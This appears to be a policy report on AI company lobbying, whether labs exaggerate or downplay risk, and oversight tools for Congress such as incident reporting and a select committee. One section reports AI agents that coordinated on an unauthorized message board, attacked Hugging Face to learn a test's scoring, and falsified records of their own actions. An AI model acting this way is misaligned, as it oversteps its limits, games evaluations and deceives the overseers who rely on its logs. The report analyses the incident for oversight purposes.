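The experiment doesn't show that donors get the policies they want. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, too few to draw much of a conclusion from, and the rate was the same in both groups. Kalla and Broockman also point out that an office might have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. Lobbyists or people who had written the member a large check might have a bigger effect, but the study included neither.

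### How much the companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). This was 22 percent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

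A 22 percent rise implies that the three spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), using CNBC's figures, gives a total of only $4.42 million: $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI. Both counts show spending going up, but they evidently don't include the same things, so it is safer to compare quarters within one of them.

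The largest technology companies still spend more. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any of them. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. ControlAI, by comparison, had about one employee briefing Congress.

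These companies don't all lobby for the same thing. Nvidia wants to sell more chips abroad, while Anthropic has generally wanted tighter limits on those sales. Anthropic lobbied on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The organization's article also reports that some companies favor more oversight and that Anthropic has funded a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

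Lobbying is also the smaller part of the industry's political spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and a few rich individuals gave more than $180 million to industry-linked election groups before the midterms. These totals show how many more chances the companies have to make their case to members, but not that any member believed what a lobbyist said.

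### Do labs exaggerate the danger to hurt their rivals?

Critics have long accused the leading AI labs of exaggerating danger to win rules that shut out their competitors. Most rules have fixed costs, and a company with billions of dollars in revenue can pay for audits, lawyers and secure data centers much more easily than a startup can. Rules that restrict open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, would also remove a free alternative to what the labs sell. In the critics' view, warnings of catastrophe both frighten Congress into acting and make the labs' products seem powerful.

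Regulatory capture usually means that an industry takes over rules meant to restrain it. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, the conservative columnist Carney (2026) argues that the big AI companies don't need to capture the rules because they originated them. Some members of Congress seem to agree. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that lawmakers suspect Anthropic of using safety as cover for a power grab. The former diplomat James Andrew Lewis told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

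Sam Altman's 2023 call for a federal license to develop the most powerful models fits this account well. A former congressional staffer also told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want to turn its existing practices into law, which costs it little and forces competitors to catch up.

Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had no profitable business to protect yet, which was a better argument in early 2024 than it is now. The other said that legal costs hardly matter to a company that can afford a billion-dollar training run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also apply only to the largest developers, so a small startup wouldn't have to comply.

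The people making this accusation have interests too. A company that wants no rules can gain a lot by telling politicians that its rival invented the danger. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate complaints about regulatory capture, citing the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among others. The firm's founders later helped fund the super PAC network Leading the Future.

### Do they play it down to avoid rules?

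The opposite accusation is that labs tell Congress too little about danger. Strict rules could delay a release by months, and a lab that falls behind could lose customers and investors. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues spoke to worried mainly that industry influence would produce weak rules or none at all. The researchers also note that many companies support regulation in public but much less in private.

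An executive can play down AI's dangers without calling AI safe, by talking freely about extinction, which is distant and hard to legislate against, but saying little about last month's failed test, which a committee could investigate. Anthropic's leaders have warned of catastrophe for years, but the company waited at least eight days to tell federal officials about the fake visa applications. By 2026, Altman was advising Congress against the kind of licensing he had once requested.

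On September 29, 2026, President Trump and technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It said that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely and that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into law, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). This wording would suit a company that wanted to appear responsible while avoiding binding rules. It would also suit a company that honestly thought the science too unsettled for a statute, so the wording alone can't show which motive the companies had.

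### Do they say what they believe?

Perhaps many people at the labs mean what they say, even when it goes against their interests. Anthropic published the blackmail test that its co-founder then had to defend before Congress. Evan Hubinger admitted that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence while it was preparing to sell shares. Hundreds of lab employees signed a letter asking for the means to slow their own industry down. Researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, who has no product to sell, share their concern.

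If labs mostly want lax rules, the cheap talk example suggests that politicians should pay close attention to such admissions. An executive who exaggerated the danger to sell a product would also be taking a large risk, because frightened politicians may impose stricter rules than the executive wanted. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar responded to the warnings with a bill to ban superintelligence, the labs' most valuable goal.

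Sincere belief and self-interest can coexist, though. Someone who thinks that superintelligence is dangerous and that their own lab is the most careful will honestly favor rules that leave that lab in the lead. A politician can accept that person's account of the danger and still get a second opinion on the rules they favor.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics such as Timnit Gebru make a different complaint, that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes. Even if every such warning is sincere, a committee that spends its hearing on superintelligence has less time for biased lending software, fake videos or chatbots that harm children. Rules on these subjects would cost companies money now, while a rule about superintelligence would apply to a product that doesn't yet exist. Companies could therefore benefit from the shift in attention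 without planning it.

Agenda-setting, or influencing which questions politicians consider, was the route of influence that came up most often in Wei and colleagues' interviews. One AI ethics researcher told them that when governments use large language models for policing or surveillance, the companies say it has nothing to do with them, and policymakers turn their attention elsewhere. The cheap talk example can't represent this problem because the politician in it already knows which question to ask.

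Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments found no such distraction among the public, but nobody has run a comparable test on Congress. Researchers could count hearing hours and bills on each subject before and after September 2026, when talk of extinction began to dominate, though the election recess would make the two periods hard to compare.

### Evidence that could settle the argument

These explanations predict different things about what companies say in private.

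| If labs mainly... | Their internal estimates of danger should be... | In private, they should ask for... |
|---|---|---|
| exaggerate to hurt rivals | lower than their public ones | costly rules that also bind smaller or open-weight competitors |
| play danger down | higher than what they tell Congress | exemptions, delays and voluntary standards |
| say what they believe | about the same as their public ones | the rules they support in public |
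| benefit from distraction | of any size | weak rules on present harms |

Current and former employees provide most of what outsiders know about labs' internal risk estimates. Samuel Marks said that senior staff are more worried than junior ones, and people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic later told Axios of doubts that the companies could safely release future models. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the idea that labs invent the danger. They are consistent with labs either believing what they say or playing the danger down. However, employees who speak up may not be typical. Risk estimates written for a lab's board would be better evidence, especially if the writers never expected Congress to read them.

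Private requests to politicians seldom become public, but a draft bill from Anthropic leaked. It let evaluators certify themselves, which gave critics little reason to think the company wanted a high barrier. Its broad preemption of state laws looked more like an attempt to limit regulation. One draft from one company can't settle the matter, particularly since Anthropic soon promised to change it.

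Companies' interests also differ. Gold and Wu reported that OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over the Senate's talks on an AI safety bill. Meta has spent heavily to fight state AI laws. Politicians will probably get a better answer by asking what a particular company would gain from a particular clause than by asking whether "the industry" is exaggerating.

Academics disagree about whether regulatory capture has already happened. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms, most often attempts to influence how people talk and think about AI. They want politicians to treat the problem as an emergency. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured yet. AI companies have gained a lot of influence since then, which may explain part of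 the disagreement, but the two groups also define capture differently. Wei and colleagues require both industry influence and a resulting policy that harms the public, while the 249 instances include attempts that may have failed. Capture is hard to demonstrate by the stricter definition while Congress has passed so little AI law, although industry pressure could be one reason it has passed so little.

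*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, adds that frightened lawmakers may make capture more likely. They realize how little they know, hurry to protect the public, and turn to the dominant companies for expertise. Congress was in roughly this position in September 2026.

### Do lawmakers believe the executives?

By the fall of 2026, many lawmakers openly distrusted AI executives, which suggests the companies had had limited success in persuading them. On the day executives had lunch with President Trump at the White House, Brian Schatz asked the Senate whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves. He was supporting a bill by Mark Warner that would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to enforce technical standards. Labs would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release.

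Schatz's argument was about incentives, and he said he wasn't questioning any individual chief executive. That approach is sensible for someone who can't check what the executives know. Warner told the Senate that every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. Ted Cruz blocked the bill because he thought it gave the board too much power, but said he shared the concern about safety, according to Roll Call.

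Lawmakers therefore seem to have largely believed people at the labs who told them AI could be dangerous, a claim that companies hoping to avoid regulation had little obvious reason to invent. Many seem to have rejected the assurance that the companies would keep AI safe without being forced to, which is what a company hoping to avoid regulation would say. This is roughly how a careful listener should treat a source that wants lax rules. But lawmakers had also just seen the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation, which may have persuaded them more than anything an executive said.

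The lawmakers who complained to Curi in October were tired of hearing executives promise prosperity and warn of doom. Their complaint was partly about style, but also that the executives' talk had stopped being informative. Both claims may well be true, but an executive who repeats them at every meeting, whatever the latest tests found, tells politicians nothing about those tests.

Other politicians trusted the industry. When reporters asked Trump why technology leaders should be allowed to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's statement of principles and its "robust internal controls", and promised no legislation. Johnson and Trump had already opposed sweeping rules before the lunch, and Schatz had already criticized the companies. This fits an older finding about congressional witnesses, quoted by Hall and Deardorff,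 that "most members of Congress hear what they want to hear". Members may choose whom to trust according to what they already want to do, which makes persuasion hard to detect.

Senator Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, while Republican leaders in the House and the White House preferred to leave safety to the companies. But he has distrusted large technology companies for years, so his position isn't good evidence that anyone changed his mind in 2026.

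AI executives may also have lost less influence than politicians' public hostility suggests. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) described an industry that was welcomed warmly at the White House but was bracing for a Democratic Congress. A senator risks little by criticizing unpopular companies five weeks before an election, so the criticism is also weak evidence of whom the senator's office relies on. The senator's staff may still use a lab's comparison of audit rules if nobody else has sent them one.

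## Ways to check what politicians are told

A senator who distrusts a lab still doesn't know whether its latest model is safe. Someone has to examine the lab's records to find out, and most congressional offices lack both the access and the expertise. Outside investigators, government testers and congressional committees could do some of this work for them. Staffers can also learn more from the briefings they already attend.

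### Outside investigators at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is probably the fullest outside investigation so far of an accident at a frontier lab. It covers the July attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between July 29 and August 16.

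OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one AI agent did and how it reasoned, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. They also talked at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200, chosen by a much simpler search. To check how complete this collection was, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcripts they came from. They concluded that agents in the collection had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. A congressional office that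 received records from a lab would have no way to run this check.

In July, press reports described a single agent that broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used a message board that OpenAI never authorized, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that only one or two agents were previously thought to be responsible. METR also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than steal the answers. Many of them had tasks they could not complete honestly.

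Legislators should also know that agents recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway, and that they looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsified passages. Greg Casar had asked OpenAI for its logs, and anyone reading them would need to know that agents had tampered with some.

It is hard to say how much of this the public would have learned without METR. OpenAI published its own account, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day, August 26. It says that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis and that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. After both reports were published, OpenAI had still not disclosed everything, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

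### What OpenAI's terms left out

The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13. The day before that agreement, METR had published a proposal for investigations of this kind. The agreement left out three of the proposal's topics: whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's plans for fixing them.

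Several OpenAI researchers said that agents had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May, but the outside investigators had agreed to terms that did not let them pursue this. Casar had asked in his letter how often OpenAI's models had exceeded their limits over the past year. OpenAI later answered him partly by citing the investigators' findings, even though they had not been allowed to look into the earlier message boards.

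OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the report, apart from the general terms of the engagement. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details about how the main model was trained and used. According to a statement on the report's first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

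METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admits that it depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other labs from inviting outsiders in, and they say this worry affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Few briefers make similar disclosures, which help a staffer judge how far to rely on the report.

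Three people had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts. They could not read them all, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also made up about 5 percent of the attackers. The model made mistakes that took them some time to catch, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

According to Axios, Cotra was on the list of speakers for Bernie Sanders's private briefing for senators on September 16, three weeks after the report came out. She was well placed to tell them which questions nobody had been allowed to investigate.

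The forum LessWrong also carried the report, as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One reader there praised the investigators but attacked OpenAI for taking credit for an independent inquiry on such restrictive terms. The reader wanted labs to give investigators the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, and wanted Congress to require it if the labs refused.

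The NTSB can subpoena records and decides for itself what to investigate and publish. The airline and the manufacturer usually help with the technical work but don't write the conclusions. A similar board for AI would remove the main weaknesses of the OpenAI inquiry, and could be cheap if it looked only at serious accidents. But it would need people who understand frontier models, and the labs pay them far more than the government does. It would also investigate only after something had gone wrong.

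### Government testing

A politician who wants to know an AI model's risks before an accident has to rely on someone who has tested it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests models for the federal government. It started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff have no product to sell, and they can check a lab's claims about abilities such as hacking.

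The government's tests have already affected releases. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for broad release after weeks of testing. The Next Web called this the first time a major American lab had released a frontier model on the government's timetable.

Congress seems to have learned little from the Commerce Department's dispute with Anthropic. On June 12, the department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everybody. The two sides settled the matter out of public view over the next 18 days. In August, Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration to complain about how Commerce had treated Anthropic. According to their letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), the department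 did not at first disclose its security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow jailbreak.

The senators also asked which agencies and officials evaluate models, how a company can appeal, and whether independent experts can take part in the testing. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, so if he had to ask who runs the tests, most of his colleagues were probably not seeing the results, though a few members may have seen some in classified form.

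Other senators had similar trouble. Chuck Schumer called on the administration to brief senators on its plans for testing frontier models, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). Maria Cantwell (D-Washington) and Mike Rounds (R-South Dakota) sent a letter urging the White House to take a more comprehensive approach to AI safety (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

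The 2026 framework for reviewing models before release is based on an executive order, and labs take part voluntarily. The five senators want to replace it with a law. Such a law could require CAISI to send its results to particular committees, with the dangerous details in a classified annex. Members could then compare the results with a lab's own briefing.

Tests before release can miss a model that a lab never plans to release. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research prototype, which a review of upcoming products would probably not have covered. The rest ran on models from the GPT-5.6 family, which the government had tested for weeks. Outsiders can't tell whether those tests should have given a warning, because the results aren't public.

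CAISI is also part of a department that promotes American industry, and its head answers to the administration. The Future of AI Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill announced in February (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), would authorize the center by law, making it harder for a future administration to close. Money also limits the center. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal 2024, and METR used computing worth 4 percent of that amount in six days.

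### Mandatory incident reporting

If labs had to report accidents, politicians would at least know there was something to ask about, and they could also see patterns. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants labs to log such incidents systematically and submit the most serious ones to a deeper investigation.

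California has the best-known rule. Under SB 53, a frontier lab must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, but the office may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027, the office must also publish a yearly summary of the reports that doesn't identify the companies.

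What AI companies must report depends on how the law defines an incident. SB 53 covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The fake visa applications that an Anthropic model sent to the State Department would probably not qualify. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack on Hugging Face does, since nobody was hurt. A lower threshold might have required OpenAI to report the unauthorized message boards in May, two months before the attack, but it would also produce many trivial reports that somebody would have to read.

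The director of national intelligence leads the White House task force that told AI labs to disclose incidents immediately. The labs' reports may therefore stay within the executive branch unless Congress demands them.

Labs can't report what they don't notice. OpenAI apparently missed the attack while it was happening, and Anthropic overlooked a whole batch of records when it searched its tests. A lab that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than a careless one and may look more dangerous, which gives companies a reason to monitor less closely.

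Aviation has a partial solution. NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for accidental violations reported within ten days. A rule for AI could set lower penalties for labs that report promptly than for labs that get caught. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to judge whether California's legislators have learned much from it.

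### The proposed select committee

Congress can already subpoena a lab's records, but no committee has both clear responsibility for AI and a large technical staff. In September, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Senate's leaders to set up a select committee on AI when the new Congress begins. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, published by his office, says the committee should have bipartisan leadership, subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation. The committee would hold hearings on subjects including national security, jobs, children, elections and energy. Representative Ted Lieu had privately pitched a similar idea to House Democratic leaders.

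Gallego argued that "Congress does not need to resolve every disagreement among experts" before responding. Congress could set up a committee without resolving them, but the committee's members would soon have to take sides on some of them if they wanted to write a bill.

A select committee could hire a few people who can read test records, and have them work on the subject for years. It could subpoena the records and review the sensitive parts in private. This would probably cost a few million dollars a year, mostly for staff.

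Some House members objected privately that the panel would clash with existing committees over jurisdiction, though most of the people Solender spoke to thought it had wide support and a decent chance of being created. A similar dispute arose in 2007, when Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on global warming and John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, fought to protect his committee's jurisdiction. The select committee could hold hearings and investigate but not send bills to the House floor. An AI committee with the same limits could still check what labs say, but it would have to persuade the standing committees to act on what it found.

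The committee might also discourage other offices from learning about AI. One senior House Democrat supported the idea of a committee because their own staff would not have to learn much about the subject. If many offices reasoned this way, the labs would need to win over only one small group of staffers, and few people elsewhere in Congress could tell whether they had succeeded.

### Where the idea stands after the midterms

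Support for a select committee grew over the autumn. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, joined the call on September 29 (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). On November 19, after Democrats had won both chambers, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two rivals for Senate majority leader. He asked each of them for a day-one plan on AI and suggested a select committee to complement the existing committees (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

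Van Hollen replied by proposing a joint committee of both chambers that would hear a range of expert opinion and develop bipartisan bills, while existing committees kept their oversight role. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, makes a similar proposal in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, because of the danger from AI that does AI research. A joint committee would spare labs and Congress from doing the same work twice, but both chambers would have to agree to create it.

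Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda. This suggests that he would rely on the existing committees, though it doesn't rule out a new one. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported on November 20 that Senate Democrats were still debating how to set up guardrails quickly.

In the House, Hakeem Jeffries was undecided in September. Democrats nominated him for speaker on November 18 (PBS News, *Democrats nominate Hakeem Jeffries to become House speaker, a historic first*, 2026) and picked Lieu for another leadership post (Williams, *House Democrats Select New Leadership Team for 2027*, 2026). The idea therefore has an advocate close to the person who would decide on it.

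The House majority could create its committee without Republican votes. Passing a resolution in the Senate is harder, because opponents can block it unless 60 senators vote to end debate, and Hickenlooper put the Democrats' likely total at no more than 56.

Earlier attempts at something similar have failed. *Bipartisan bill proposes blue ribbon panel* (2023), from Representative Lieu's office, describes a bill to create a 20-member commission on AI, with each party choosing half the members. The commission would have written three reports over two years. Congress never passed the bill, and the first report would have become outdated.

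Existing committees won't have to wait for any of this. Democrats will control subpoenas in both chambers from January 3, 2027, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the technology investigations that members have promised. In a statement of November 23, Jeffries promised one into "business malfeasance by NVIDIA and corrupt abuse of power" by the commerce secretary. He may be right, but a committee that announces its conclusion before investigating is less likely to notice evidence against it. Companies will also find it easier to dismiss its findings as partisan.

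### Bringing back technology assessment

Van Hollen also wants to re-establish the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and keep it independent of the executive branch. OTA could give members of Congress an expert assessment of a lab's claims from outside both the lab and the administration. Congress would need to appoint a board and fund the office, which would cost about $33 million a year in 2019 dollars if it returned to its peak size.

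OTA's subpoena power would be more useful for AI than it was for most of the office's old subjects, because a few companies hold so much of the evidence. But a majority of the board must approve a subpoena, and the board is split evenly between the parties, so at least one member would have to vote with the other party.

Speed would be the main problem for a revived Office of Technology Assessment, because companies can release several generations of frontier models in the time the original office took to finish some of its studies. The new office would have to answer narrower questions in weeks. The Government Accountability Office already does this for some committees, and expanding its science team might be quicker than building a new agency, but the team would still not have enough access to unreleased models.

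### Hearing from both sides at once

Staffers can improve their briefings without a new law, for example by inviting a critic to the same meeting as the lab and sending each of them the other's main claims a day or two before. The critic may know which published result the lab has left out, and the lab can correct the critic on any misunderstanding of how its model works.

When Anthropic's confidential draft bill leaked, critics found its weak points within days, and Anthropic agreed to change part of it. If Anthropic had allowed it, the offices that had received the draft could have gotten much of the same criticism earlier by sending it to one opponent.

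The value of a paired briefing depends on who gives it. Two labs may disagree about export rules but both want Congress to override state laws. An office can also create a false balance by matching a well-supported finding with a lone dissenter. If only the lab has had access to the model, the critic can do little more than ask for the records.

Opening a meeting to the public lets in critics whom nobody thought to invite. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected in 2023 to Schumer's closed forums. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they call the forums a consequential mistake and want the next leader to work in the open. They have a strong case for most AI subjects, but not for classified briefings on security flaws, where a committee could instead bring in an outside expert with a clearance.

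### Asking what is missing

A briefer chooses what to show, so a staffer learns a good deal by asking about the rest. These questions would suit most meetings with a lab:

- Which tests did you run on this model that you haven't mentioned today?
- Who outside the company has seen the full records, and who chose what they saw?
- What did they ask for and not get?
- Could you remove anything from their report before it came out?
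- What result would have made you delay the release?

METR's report answers the middle three questions for the Hugging Face investigation. This shows that a lab can allow such answers without revealing its secrets. Advocates should be asked similar questions, such as which experts disagree with them and what evidence would change their minds.

In a private meeting with a congressional staffer, an AI lab can refuse to answer a question or answer it vaguely, and nobody else will know. But the staffer can write the question down and give it to a committee, which can ask it again at a hearing or in writing. If the staffer's office doesn't know enough to understand the lab's answer, it could ask the Government Accountability Office to review the answer.

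### Asking who pays

House committees already make witnesses disclose some of their interests. Under the "Truth in Testimony" rule, a witness from outside government must list any recent federal grants or contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing. The witness must also say whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director, of any organization with an interest in the subject. Witnesses don't have to disclose money from a lab or a private foundation, and the rule doesn't cover private briefings.

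A politician's office could ask every briefer, in the email confirming the meeting, who funds their work and whether they own shares in an AI company. This costs nothing, and it would treat a professor with a Google grant the same as a nonprofit that depends on Dustin Moskovitz's money. Groups that receive money through donor-advised funds may be unable to answer fully.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire, however. For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised discounted what they heard, but not by enough, and ended up worse off than without the disclosure.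 The experiment tested students guessing at coins, so its results may not apply to staffers who deal with lobbyists every day. Still, a staffer who learns that a briefer has a stake in the outcome would do better to find a second source than to guess how much to discount the first.
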